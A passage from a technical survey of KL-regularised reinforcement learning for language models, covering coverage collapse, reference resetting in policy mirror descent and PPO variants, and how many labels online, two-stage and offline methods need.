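Mei and Osband instead weight each response's contribution to the gradient by a factor that depends on its advantage and its rarity, so that rare, bad responses count for very little. In the limiting version, only better-than-average responses count. In the three-response example, the best response's score then rises at 0.0098 while the runner-up's falls at 0.0016, so the best response becomes more likely from the start. They prove that when training starts near a policy that almost always gives a suboptimal response, the time to escape grows only with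 the logarithm of the initial odds against the best response. The proof assumes that each response has its own score, and they give a counterexample in which shared parameters leave the learner stuck. In a test with a small neural network on handwritten digits, however, the method recovered from bad starts faster than plain policy gradient.

### Earlier lower bounds

Researchers already knew that softmax policy gradient could be slow for other reasons. Mei and colleagues show that, without a penalty, the error after t steps is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the next best. This bound implies only that the number of steps needed to reach an error of ε grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

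A second paper from the same year, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, shows that any method of this kind must be sensitive to its starting point. Huang and colleagues describe the paper's lower bound as inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability and to the reward gap. With an initial probability of 1/6 and a gap of 3ε, this bound is again of order 1/ε.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove a much larger bound, also with exact gradients and no penalty. Their problems have at most three actions per state, and the learner starts with a uniform policy. Even so, the number of steps can be as large as

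|S| raised to the power 2^(c/(1 − γ)), divided by the learning rate

where |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor and c is a constant. The difficulty comes from delayed rewards along a chain of states. The time to learn each state is at least of the order of the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If we ignore constants, 10,000 steps at one state become about 10³⁰ ten states later. This mechanism needs a long horizon, whereas coverage collapse can happen with a single prompt and a single response. Li and colleagues suggested that proper regularisation might be necessary for faster convergence, but Theorem 2.1 shows that a reverse-KL penalty towards a good base model is not always enough.

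### From the worst case to real training

Theorem 2.1 proves that good base coverage and a KL penalty alone cannot guarantee fast training. It does not show that typical runs collapse. Huang and colleagues design a new problem for each ε, in which the second-best response is only 3ε worse than the best. At ε = 0.0001, a learner stuck on the second-best response gets a reward of 0.9997 out of 1, so it loses almost nothing. The stall matters more if the reward gap is large, as in their simulation, or if people care about the best response for reasons that the reward barely reflects.

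Collapse also requires more than two levels of reward. If correct answers to a prompt earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer. J, the average reward minus the KL penalty, starts at the base model's success rate, and exact gradient steps that are small enough never lower it. Since the penalty is never negative, the success rate on that prompt never falls below its starting value. With graded scores, such as those from a reward model, the policy can collapse onto a second-best answer. When many prompts share parameters, the success rate on one prompt can also fall while the overall average rises.

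Unlike the theorem's setting, real training shares parameters across responses and estimates the gradient from samples. Shared parameters can spread progress from one response to similar ones, or cause interference between them. Sampling probably makes a deep collapse harder to escape. If the best response has a probability of one in ten billion, a batch of 1,000 samples will almost never contain it, whereas the exact gradient always includes its small contribution.

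Training a language model can also stall when its responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for such a prompt vanishes, even if the reward is far from the best possible. In experiments, this was common on a fine-tuning benchmark and made reward rise extremely slowly. A short phase of supervised training on as few as 1% of the prompts could be enough to help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward models and supports it with experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It finds that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly than a less accurate one if it gives the language model's responses very similar scores.

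A learner that almost always gives the second-best response gets rewards that hardly vary. But a model can also start with rewards that hardly vary, without its best responses first becoming less likely. To detect coverage collapse, developers would have to track the probability of those best responses during training, for example by checking how often repeated samples include a response as good as the base model's best.

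## Does moving the reference to the latest policy restore convergence?

With a fixed reference, a penalty strong enough to prevent coverage collapse also keeps the learner too close to the base model to reach near-optimal reward. Resetting the reference avoids this conflict. The learner trains for a while under a strong penalty, then a copy of it becomes the new reference and training continues. In theory this restores fast convergence, but the proofs cover only simple policies and require the learner to solve each round accurately before the next reset.

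### Exact resets

If the learner maximises each round's objective exactly, resetting the reference is mirror descent without a fixed penalty. Each round adds ηr(y) to the log-probability of response y before normalising, where η = 1/β, so after t rounds from the base model

πₜ(y) = π_base(y) exp(tηr(y)) / Zₜ

This is the tilted policy for a reference fixed at the base model and a penalty coefficient of 1/(tη). Averaged over prompts, the earlier bound on lost reward becomes

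(best reward) − (average reward of πₜ) ≤ log(C)/(ηt)

where C is the base model's coverage. Huang and colleagues also prove this directly. In each round, the logarithm of the probability of an optimal response rises by at least η times the reward still missing at the end of the round. If the base model gives an optimal response with probability p, that logarithm can rise by only log(1/p) in total, so the missing reward has to shrink. The probability of an optimal response never falls, so exact resets cannot cause coverage collapse.

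Here is the three-response example at η = 1.

| Rounds | Equivalent fixed β | Best response | Average reward | KL from previous policy | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.116 | 0.873 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.254 | 0.925 | 0.0009 | 0.18 |
| 21 | 0.048 | 0.505 | 0.951 | 0.0012 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.0002 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.9996 | 0.99996 | 0.000002 | 2.30 |

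The first round raises the best response's probability only from 0.10 to 0.116. Each later round also moves the policy only a little, but the changes add up. By round 100, the learner is almost as far from the base model as a policy that always gives the best response.

The final policy depends only on the product of η and the number of rounds, so ten rounds at η = 1 give the same policy as one round at η = 10. Resets therefore make each round easier without changing which policies exact optimisation can reach. Each reset also weakens the total penalty for moving away from the base model. Developers who want the model to stay near the base have to limit the number of rounds or add a second penalty.

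*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) penalises divergence from both a fixed reference and the latest policy, as in the earlier mirror-descent update. If the long-run values of the responses stay the same, the policy settles at the tilted policy for the fixed reference. With only resets to the latest policy, it would keep moving further away.

### Why a strong penalty makes each round easier

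Within a round, the learner has to approach the round's target, which is πₜ reweighted by exp(ηr). For policies whose scores are linear in a set of features, Huang and colleagues prove a relative of the gradient-domination inequality from the previous section:

(shortfall in the round's objective) ≤ ½ M × (gradient · remaining path)

M is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a response to the learner's. The second factor is the dot product of the gradient with the vector from the learner's parameters to the target's. A small gradient therefore guarantees that the round is nearly finished only if M is small.

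The penalty limits M because a strong penalty puts the target close to the policy the round starts from. After K exact gradient steps on a single prompt, the shortfall is at most

η exp(ηD) D² (1 + ηD) / (2K)

where D is a bound on the spread of the rewards. If D = 1 and η = 1, this is 2.7/K. With one fixed reference, getting close to the best reward may require η = 100, and the bound becomes about 10⁴⁷/K. An upper bound this large doesn't by itself prove that training is slow, but the hard problem from the previous section shows that exponential slowdowns do occur with a fixed reference.

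### How accurate each round must be

Exact updates are infeasible for a language model, so Huang and colleagues analyse approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). Each round has two steps:

1. Make the current policy πₜ the reference, which sets the round's target.
2. Train from πₜ with any method that approaches the target, and call the result πₜ₊₁.

Their main theorem says that T rounds lose at most log(2C)/(ηT) of reward, almost the same as with exact updates, as long as every round ends with

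KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ target) ≤ 1/(64 C T² log(eT))

The factor of C is needed because reverse KL increases only slightly when the learner loses a rare response. If the target gives a response probability 1/C and the learner drops it entirely, the learner's KL divergence from the target is only about 1/C, so the tolerance must be well below that. The factor of T² prevents small errors from accumulating. To keep the best response's probability from halving over T rounds, each round's error in its log-probability should be of order 1/T, and KL divergence grows with the square of such errors.

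For a base model with C = 10, a penalty of η = 1 and a target error of 0.1, the theorem requires 30 rounds and a KL tolerance of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. In the table above, one round in the middle of training typically moves the policy by about 0.001, more than a thousand times the tolerance.

The theorem also guarantees that, on most prompts, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does. The guaranteed share of prompts is 76% after 30 rounds and 82% after 1,000, and reaching 95% would take about e⁹⁹ rounds. The remaining prompts could lose coverage, although the bound on average reward still includes them.

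### PPO with resets

Huang and colleagues apply the theorem to a simplified PPO without clipping. In each round, the learner samples a batch of responses and takes K gradient steps on it, using importance weights to correct for the change in policy since sampling. The KL penalty is for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. After K steps, the updated policy becomes the new reference and generates the next batch.

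The guarantee assumes that both the policy's scores and the rewards are linear in the same fixed features. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector, so B is an upper bound on the reward. With η = 1/B, no response ever becomes more than e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as under the reference, and the ratio M never exceeds e⁴ (about 55). Neither limit depends on the target error ε or on coverage.

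The number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε, and each round needs about C/ε² gradient steps to meet the tolerance. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total is therefore

CB³/ε³

gradient steps. The number of sampled responses is larger by a factor of about d, the number of features.

When the base model has worse coverage, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, but the work within each round grows in direct proportion. If C rises from 10 to a million, the number of rounds needed for an error of 0.1 at η = 1 rises from 30 to 146, while the work per round rises by a factor of more than a million.

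In the hard problem that makes plain policy gradient exponentially slow, C and B are constants, so about 1/ε³ steps are enough with resets. The advantage over a fixed penalty is provable only when ε is very small. Ignoring constants, 1/ε³ is a billion at ε = 0.001, whereas the lower bound for a fixed penalty is only 680 steps. At ε = 0.00001, 10¹⁵ steps are enough with resets, while a fixed penalty needs at least 5 × 10³⁴.

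Huang and colleagues extend the argument to a version that generates a fresh batch for every gradient step but still penalises distance from πₜ. This version has no importance weights to control, but it needs the strong penalty too. The reference therefore has a benefit separate from correcting for old samples.

### What clipping adds

PPO normally limits the effect of large importance weights. If one response in a batch of 1,000 has become 1,000 times as likely since sampling, it can count for as much as all the others together without a limit. Clipping caps the weight in the reward term, so once a rewarded response's weight passes the cap, making that response more likely brings no further gain.

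Huang and colleagues add clipping to the version with resets and a KL penalty. They clip the weights to between exp(−2ηR) and exp(2ηR) when rewards lie between −R and R. This is the narrowest range guaranteed to contain the round's target. At η = 1/R, the range is 0.14 to 7.4. Halving η strengthens the penalty and narrows the range to 0.37 to 2.7. They therefore suggest tuning the clipping range and the penalty together, with tighter clipping when the penalty is stronger.

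Clipping reduces the number of samples needed when probability ratios might become very large. The sample guarantee, again of order C/ε³, holds for any finite set of policies, linear or not, that includes every round's target. However, it depends on the learner finding a policy that nearly maximises the clipped objective, and the proof doesn't give the number of gradient steps this takes. For linear policies, the KL penalty already keeps the ratios inside a suitable range, so clipping has no theoretical benefit.

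Clipping only removes the incentive for the new policy to move further outside the range, so shared parameters can still push a ratio past the limit. Whether clipping without a KL penalty can preserve coverage is an open question. The analysis also clips weights on raw rewards, whereas PPO and GRPO first subtract a baseline, which can change a reward's sign and therefore which limit applies.

### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

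Another family of methods makes similar updates without importance weights. Taking the logarithm of the formula for a round's target gives one equation for each response:

β log [π(y)/πₜ(y)] = r(y) − b

where b is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) under πₜ. The learner can sample responses from πₜ and fit the left-hand side to the right by least squares. This amounts to a penalty for leaving πₜ, because a large change in probability fits the equation only if the reward justifies it.

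Kimi K1.5 and K2 use the average reward in place of b, which is infeasible to compute exactly. In the three-response example, b is 0.850 at β = 1 and 0.907 at β = 0.1, while the average reward is 0.820 at both, so the substitution is more accurate when the penalty is stronger.

With this substitution, the squared loss becomes the error in fitting the target plus β² KL(πₜ ‖ π)². Huang and colleagues control the resulting bias by strengthening the penalty as the target error shrinks, which requires more rounds. The benefit is that the loss is convex for linear policies, so gradient descent cannot stall far from its minimum. Xu and colleagues identified the extra penalty on large probability ratios and showed that it persists as β approaches zero. For right-or-wrong rewards, its coefficient approaches p(1 − p)/2, where p is the current success rate.

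Estimating b from samples also leaves some bias, which shrinks with more responses per prompt, and can make updates erratic. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time, β is 0.05, and training uses 16 responses to a prompt. The target log-ratio for a wrong answer is estimated from the other 15. If they are all wrong, the target is zero, whether training estimates b or uses the average reward instead. If one is right, the target is −17.3 with the estimated b and −1.3 with the average reward. In Xu and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-7B, training with an estimated b was very unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β.

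REBEL (Gao and colleagues, 2024) removes b by comparing two responses to the same prompt. It fits β times the difference in their log-ratios to the difference in their rewards. Gao and colleagues assume that the sampling distribution covers good responses well enough. Huang and colleagues prove that sampling both responses from the latest policy is sufficient for linear policies, because resets preserve the base model's coverage.

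The table gives their guarantees for linear policies, leaving out B and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Penalty | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with resets, no clipping | η constant | C/ε³ | Cd/ε³ |
| Kimi, average reward | η of order √ε/C^(1/4) | C^(5/4)/ε^(7/2) | C^(5/4)d/ε^(7/2) |
| Kimi, estimated b | η constant | C/ε³ | C^(3/2)d/ε⁴ |
| REBEL, latest policy | η of order log C | C/ε³ | C/ε³ |

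These are upper bounds, so their order may not predict which method trains a language model fastest. Xu and colleagues compared the average-reward method with GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes importance weights for whole responses. They averaged the scores over the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | Kimi, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 13.8% | 19.6% |
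| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32.2% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

On the smaller model, policy gradient with fresh samples at every step scored 18.5%. Much of the average-reward method's advantage over GRPO may therefore come from handling old samples better. The average-reward method was more than four times as fast as policy gradient because it generated responses in larger batches. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of resetting the reference.

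### Using the policy that generated the data

In asynchronous training, there may be no single latest policy to use as the reference. Language-model agents can take minutes to finish a task, and the learner keeps changing while older copies generate responses. Zhang's method, KLPO, uses the copy that generated each response as that response's reference, and again fits log-ratios to rewards.

KLPO's gradient is the gradient of the regularised objective with the importance weight removed. If the learner has become 1,000 times as likely as the old copy to give a response, an importance-weighted method multiplies that response's contribution by 1,000. KLPO uses only the logarithm of this ratio, about 6.9, so it needs no clipping.

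Zhang sets the unknown b to the value that gives the best fit, which is the average reward plus β KL(old copy ‖ learner). REBEL applies this method to pairs of responses. For whole responses, estimating b still requires several responses to the same prompt or a separate prediction. KLPO therefore also has a token-level version that replaces the reward with the token's advantage, which is how much better that token is than the old copy's average choice at that point. Advantages average to zero, so b reduces to the KL term, which now compares two next-token distributions. Training software can calculate this term exactly, so one response per prompt is enough, and the gradient can use the final reward without a separate network to estimate advantages.

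The guarantees for APMD don't carry over directly to this token-level version. Its target generally differs from the whole-response target, and data from copies of different ages give the learner several targets at once. Zhang shows that the learner then settles on a compromise that depends on the mix of ages, even if the network can represent any policy. Convergence analysis and large-scale tests of KLPO remain future work.

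### Why fresh samples are not enough

A method can train on the learner's latest responses and still keep a fixed reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, and its online version samples those pairs from the current learner. The log-ratios in the DPO loss keep the base model in the denominator, so every round has the same target. Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO is therefore prone to coverage collapse.

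For the squared-loss version with known rewards, the connection is exact if the learner samples new pairs at every step. Let

h(y) = β log [π(y)/π_base(y)] − r(y)

The loss is the average of [h(y) − h(y′)]² over pairs of responses from the learner. Differentiating it while holding the sampling distribution fixed gives −4β∇J, where J is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Gradient descent on this loss therefore makes the same updates as plain policy gradient on J with the learning rate multiplied by 4β. The exponential lower bound from the previous section applies whenever 4β times the original learning rate is at most 1/5.

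REBEL differs from this version of online DPO only in its reference. If REBEL resets its reference after each batch and fits that batch accurately, it follows a series of nearby targets instead of one distant target.

### A forerunner in games

Perolat and colleagues also used a moving reference in 2022 to train DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Their method, regularised Nash dynamics, changes each player's reward to penalise departures from a reference policy, lets the players learn until they approach the regularised equilibrium, and then makes that equilibrium the new reference.

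Matching pennies shows why moving the reference to the latest policy helps. Suppose the players' references are slightly off the true equilibrium, where each plays heads half the time. Measured in log-odds, the regularised equilibrium's distance from the true one is β/√(1 + β²) times the references' distance. At β = 0.1, about a tenth of the error remains. At β = 1, 71% remains, but moving the references seven times would reduce the error to about 9% of its original size.

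The stronger penalty also makes the players converge much faster within each round. With simultaneous updates and the best step sizes, they halve their distance from the regularised equilibrium every two updates at β = 1, compared with every 140 at β = 0.1. Seven rounds of ten updates at β = 1 reduce the original error to about a tenth. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the same 70 updates take the players only about 30% of the way to their regularised equilibrium.

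Resetting too often would undo this benefit. If the players reset their references after every update, no penalty pulls them back towards an earlier policy, and they spiral away from the equilibrium. In games like this one, the method converges because of the learning between resets.

### How many steps between resets?

The same problem arises when a single learner follows the gradient. Just after the reference is reset to the current policy, the KL penalty has zero gradient. Resetting after every gradient step is therefore the same as training without a penalty, which can cause coverage collapse. The first step of a squared-loss method also follows the ordinary reward gradient, up to a scale factor.

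The penalty may have little effect when the policy takes only a few small steps from the reference. In the three-response example, the first gradient step at a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the best response's log-probability by about 0.005. With β = 1, the penalty adds only about 0.005 to that response's net reward on the second step, while the reward gap between the two good responses is 0.1.

Huang and colleagues tested five intervals between resets of the reference in their simulation with 100 bad responses. The runs with resets used a much stronger penalty than the run with a fixed reference (β = 1.28 instead of 0.042) and the same learning rate of 1. Resetting every 100 steps reached a reward of 0.99 in 2,911 steps, compared with 7,364 for the fixed reference. Resetting every 10 steps was fastest, at 520 steps. Longer intervals were slower, and so was resetting after every step.

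The exact formula gives about 30 rounds for this problem. The run with 100 steps per round also needed about 30 rounds, so it must have solved each round's optimisation almost perfectly. The run with 10 steps per round needed 52 rounds, but only 520 steps in total, compared with about 3,000. So in this small problem, the learner could be much less accurate in each round than the theorem requires.

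For the earlier case of C = 10, η = 1 and a target error of 0.1, the general bound with D = 1 would require about seven million exact gradient steps in each of the 30 rounds to meet the tolerance. Huang and colleagues report that language-model training commonly uses one to four steps per batch. Xu and colleagues used 16 in their main runs, each on a different part of the batch. Both are far too few to meet the theorem's condition, although the simulation suggests that the condition is far stricter than necessary.

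The linear model also leaves out much of what happens in a real network, since its features stay fixed during training. An exact round adds a multiple of the reward's weights to the policy's parameters, which works only if the rewards are linear in those features, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the base model's features don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, the learner can't represent the target policy. Huang and colleagues have a more general theorem that compares the learner with any chosen policy, but their bounds on gradient steps still assume linear policies.

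When a whole response counts as one action, small changes to its tokens multiply. If the learner makes every token in a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely, well above the limit of about 3,000 in the proof for PPO without clipping. The theory also doesn't cover agents that act over several rounds of interaction, where an early choice affects which situations they meet later.

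## How much feedback does the penalty save, and how does that depend on the reference?

The bounds on gradient steps in earlier sections assume that the reward function is known. When rewards come from people, the learner must estimate them from human labels, which take time and money to collect. The number of labels is separate from the number of gradient steps, because the learner can take many steps on one batch of labels, and a reward model trained on that batch can score new responses without further human work. Theory about how many labels are needed usually assumes that the learner can compute the tilted policy exactly for any estimated reward, so it leaves out optimisation problems such as coverage collapse.

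### Why small reward errors cost so little

Suppose the learner estimates the rewards and adopts the tilted policy for its estimates. If the estimate for response y is wrong by Δ(y), the log-probability of y is off by ηΔ(y), apart from a shared constant. By the shortfall identity, the loss in J is a KL divergence divided by η, and KL grows with the square of small differences in log-probability. Therefore

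J(πᵦ) − J(π) ≤ η × (average of Δ(y)²)

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove this inequality in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The average is over a policy tilted by rewards between the estimated and true rewards. In the exact version, the variance of Δ replaces the average square, so an error that is the same for every response has no effect.

In the three-response example at η = 10, a learner that estimates the best response's reward as 0.98 instead of 1 loses 0.00035. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter of that, 0.00009. Without a penalty, the learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If it picks the worse of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.02, it loses the full 0.02, and halving the error only halves the loss.

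With n labels, the typical error is of order 1/√n, so the loss is of order η/n with the penalty and 1/√n without it. Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes about η/ε labels instead of 1/ε². At η = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 10,000 labels with the penalty and 1,000,000 without it, ignoring constants and the complexity of the reward functions.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for ε below 1/256 and η above 4. On some problems, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

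min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N

labels, where N is the number of reward functions it takes to approximate every candidate to within ε. The saving disappears once η reaches 1/ε, which is 1,000 here.

### Sampling in two stages

This calculation assumes that the labels cover the kinds of response the learner ends up giving. But the learner can't sample from the tilted policy before it knows the rewards. Zhao and colleagues solve this with two rounds of labelling:

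1. Sample m responses from the reference, collect ratings and fit a reward function by least squares.
2. Tilt the reference by the fitted rewards, sample n responses from the result and collect ratings. Then refit the rewards on all the data and tilt the reference again.

The first round only has to estimate each reward to within 1/η. Errors of this size shift the policy's log-probabilities by a small constant, so no policy that matters in the proof makes a response more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the intermediate policy does. The second round of labels can then correct the remaining errors where they affect the final policy.

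The cost of the first round depends on a coefficient D. Take two candidate reward functions and a response. D² is the largest possible value of

(difference between the two functions at that response)² / (their average squared difference over the reference's responses)

When D is small, two functions that agree on the reference's typical responses must nearly agree everywhere. With m labels, the average squared error on those responses is about 1/m, so the squared error on any response is at most about D²/m. Reducing this bound to 1/η² takes η²D² labels.

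If each response has its own unrelated reward, D² is one over the reference's smallest probability, or 10 in the three-response example. If rewards are linear in d features, a well-chosen reference can bring D² down to order d, however many responses there are. Unlike coverage, D doesn't depend on which responses are good. A reference that gives the best of three responses 98% of the time and each of the others 1% has an almost perfect coverage of 1.02, but its D² is 100 because its samples contain little information about the other two.

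Altogether, the method needs on the order of

max(η²D², η/ε) × log N

labels. At η = 10 and ε = 0.001, the second round takes 10,000 and the first takes 100D², so the reference's coverage dominates once D² exceeds 100. However, the first round doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Earlier analyses multiplied the whole cost by a coverage coefficient.

These figures are for direct ratings. For comparisons between two responses, Zhao and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to the other equal the difference between their rewards. The bound then gains a factor of e^B, where B is the largest reward. When one response is much better than the other, people nearly always prefer it, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap.

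### The saving disappears for plain reward

In all these results, ε is the loss on the regularised objective. The tilted policy can lose up to log(1/p)/η of plain reward, where p is the reference's probability of an optimal response. Guaranteeing a plain loss of at most ε therefore requires η to be at least log(1/p)/ε, which makes η/ε at least log(1/p)/ε². With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, η is 2,300 and the second round takes 2.3 million labels, more than the million that a learner without a penalty needs. The first round takes 5.3 million times D² labels. Ji and colleagues point out that methods with KL penalties still face the 1/ε² lower bound when judged by plain reward.

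Some problems need a much smaller η because the second-best response is clearly worse. In the three-response example, η = 67 reduces the plain loss to 0.001, and η/ε is only 67,000. But this problem is also easy without a penalty, since telling apart two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 takes about 1/0.1² = 100 labels for each. The penalty saves labels only if the tilted policy is the goal, for example because staying near the reference is valuable in its own right.

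### Learning while acting

A recommender system has to serve users while it learns, so its early mistakes count too. Regret measures these mistakes as the total shortfall in J over T rounds. Ji and colleagues study an algorithm called KL-UCB on a single prompt with K possible responses. KL-UCB scores each response by its average rating plus a bonus that shrinks as the response collects more ratings, and then tilts the reference by these scores.

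The bonus makes the estimates too high. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves that the loss is then at most η times the average squared error over the learner's own responses, which are exactly the ones it collects ratings for. After N ratings, a response's squared error is about 1/N, so the total loss from giving it repeatedly is at most about η(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows only logarithmically.

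Summing over responses gives a regret of order ηK log T. Ji and colleagues prove an upper bound with one extra factor of log T, and a lower bound of order ηK log(T/(η²K)). Both bounds apply when η is at most √(T/K). For four responses and a million rounds, this threshold is η = 500. When η is larger, meaning the penalty is weaker, regret is of order √(KT), as in ordinary bandit problems. In simulations of that size, worst-case regret without a penalty grew in proportion to √T. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and a stronger penalty slowed it more.

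The reference's quality doesn't appear in these bounds, because the bonus makes the learner explore on its own. The bounds instead include a factor of K, which would be astronomically large for whole responses from a language model. Versions for general reward functions replace K with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times the learner can encounter an input whose reward it can't predict from earlier ones. This can also be very large.

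Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove this factor by dropping the bonus. Their learner samples from the tilted policy for its current estimates, and its regret is of order

η e^(2η) log T log(NT)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any two tilted policies' probabilities for a given response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). Ratings from any round are therefore informative about every later policy, and the reference's randomness provides the exploration. The bound is 7.4 at η = 1 but 485 million at η = 10. Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB over 5,000 rounds on a small problem with three prompts and three responses. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but KL-UCB did better once the penalty was weak enough.

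### What a fixed dataset must cover

A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect more labels for a response that looks promising. Suppose the reference gives one common response 90% of the time, and that response succeeds half the time. The other 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 rare responses, each of which succeeds 10% of the time. A dataset of 10,000 labels contains each rare response about once. By luck, about 100 of them succeed on their only try and appear perfect.

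At η = 10, the tilted policy for these estimates gives the 100 lucky responses 62% of the time. Its true success rate is about 25%, compared with 46% for the reference. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it allows an estimated advantage of 0.5 to multiply a response's odds by e⁵ (about 150), however few labels support that estimate.

Where KL-UCB adds a bonus, pessimism, a standard remedy in offline learning, subtracts an amount that is larger for responses with fewer labels. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, subtract √(4 log(2SA/δ)/N) from a response's average rating, where S is the number of prompts, A the number of responses, δ the allowed chance of failure and N the number of labels for that response. With δ = 0.05, this lowers the common response's estimate by about 0.07 and a rare one's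 by 6.5. The learner then gives the common response almost every time and succeeds about half the time. It would also ignore a rare response that was perfect.

When every estimate is too low, the loss is at most η times the average squared error over the tilted policy's responses, so the dataset only has to cover those responses. C* measures this coverage as the largest ratio of the tilted policy's probability for a response to the reference's. It is 2.5 in the three-response example. Ji, Di and colleagues credit *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) with showing that this kind of coverage is necessary and sufficient for a fast rate.

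They then show that with n labels, the shortfall in J is of order √(SAC*/n) at first and ηSAC*/n once n exceeds about η²SAC*. Their lower bounds match both rates up to logarithmic factors. In the three-response example at η = 10, the faster rate starts at about 750 labels. Reaching a shortfall of 0.001 takes about 75,000 labels, compared with 7.5 million at the slower rate.

Fast rates are possible without pessimism, but they need either broader coverage or far more data, as this table of known upper bounds shows.

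| Method | Requirement | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|
| KL only | Data that determine rewards everywhere (small D) | ηD² log N/n |
| KL only | Samples from the reference | η e^η log N/n |
| KL with pessimism | Data that cover the tilted policy (small C*) | ηSAC*/n |

At η = 10, ηe^η is about 220,000, so the second bound is no use for the dataset of 10,000 labels with the lucky responses.

The exponential factor can be much larger in problems with many steps. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, the bound for Q-learning with a KL penalty contains e^(ηH(H+1)), where H is the number of steps. This is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for ten steps at η = 1. Adding pessimism removes the factor and keeps the fast rate. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the fast rate with pessimism to forward KL,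 which needs a different proof.

Using several references doesn't necessarily improve coverage. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of reverse-KL penalties is equivalent to a single penalty towards the references' weighted geometric mean. If one model gives a response with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.00001, their geometric mean with equal weights is 0.001 before normalising. If any reference gives a response zero probability, the combined reference does too, which rules that response out.

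### Why online samples help

Standard DPO aims for the tilted policy but trains only on a fixed set of comparisons. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* how its penalty can fail on responses outside the dataset. Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference policy produces only the first two. Comparisons between these two determine the learner's relative odds of giving each, but not how much probability it gives to the third.

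Song and colleagues' counterexample works even if the rewards implied by the learner's log-ratios are almost exactly right on the first two responses. If both are too low by 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probabilities of those responses add up to e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. The third response gets the remaining 9.5%, so J is minus infinity. A language model's reference gives every response some probability, so the loss would be finite but could still be large. If the reference's probability for the third response were 10⁻²⁰, that response alone would add a penalty of about 0.4.

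DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, which means a limit on how many times more likely a response can be under any policy than under the reference. Online reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference, because it measures the penalty on the learner's own responses. The local limit is never larger than the global one, but it can still be huge, because a small KL divergence allows very large ratios on rare responses.

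Zhao and colleagues sharpen the online result. If C is the local coefficient, Song and colleagues' bound implies about C²/ε² labels, and the curvature of the penalty reduces this to Cη/ε. With C = 100, η = 10 and ε = 0.001, the number falls from ten billion to one million.

The online samples in Song and colleagues' argument need no labels. Their method, HyPO, adds a reverse-KL penalty to DPO and estimates that penalty from the learner's own responses. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

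| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL is clear for both models, but the gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller one, since each figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, which trains a separate reward model.

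New labels help differently, by correcting the reward estimates. In the example with 1,000 rare responses, the misled policy produces the lucky ones 62% of the time. Another 1,000 labels from that policy would include about six for each lucky response, most of them failures. The second round of two-stage sampling corrects the estimates in this way.

### A penalty that tracks uncertainty

If new labels are unavailable, a different penalty can limit the damage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, start from how reward errors grow when the learner moves away from the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the learner's responses is at most

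√[(average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the learner's responses) × (average squared error over the reference's responses)]

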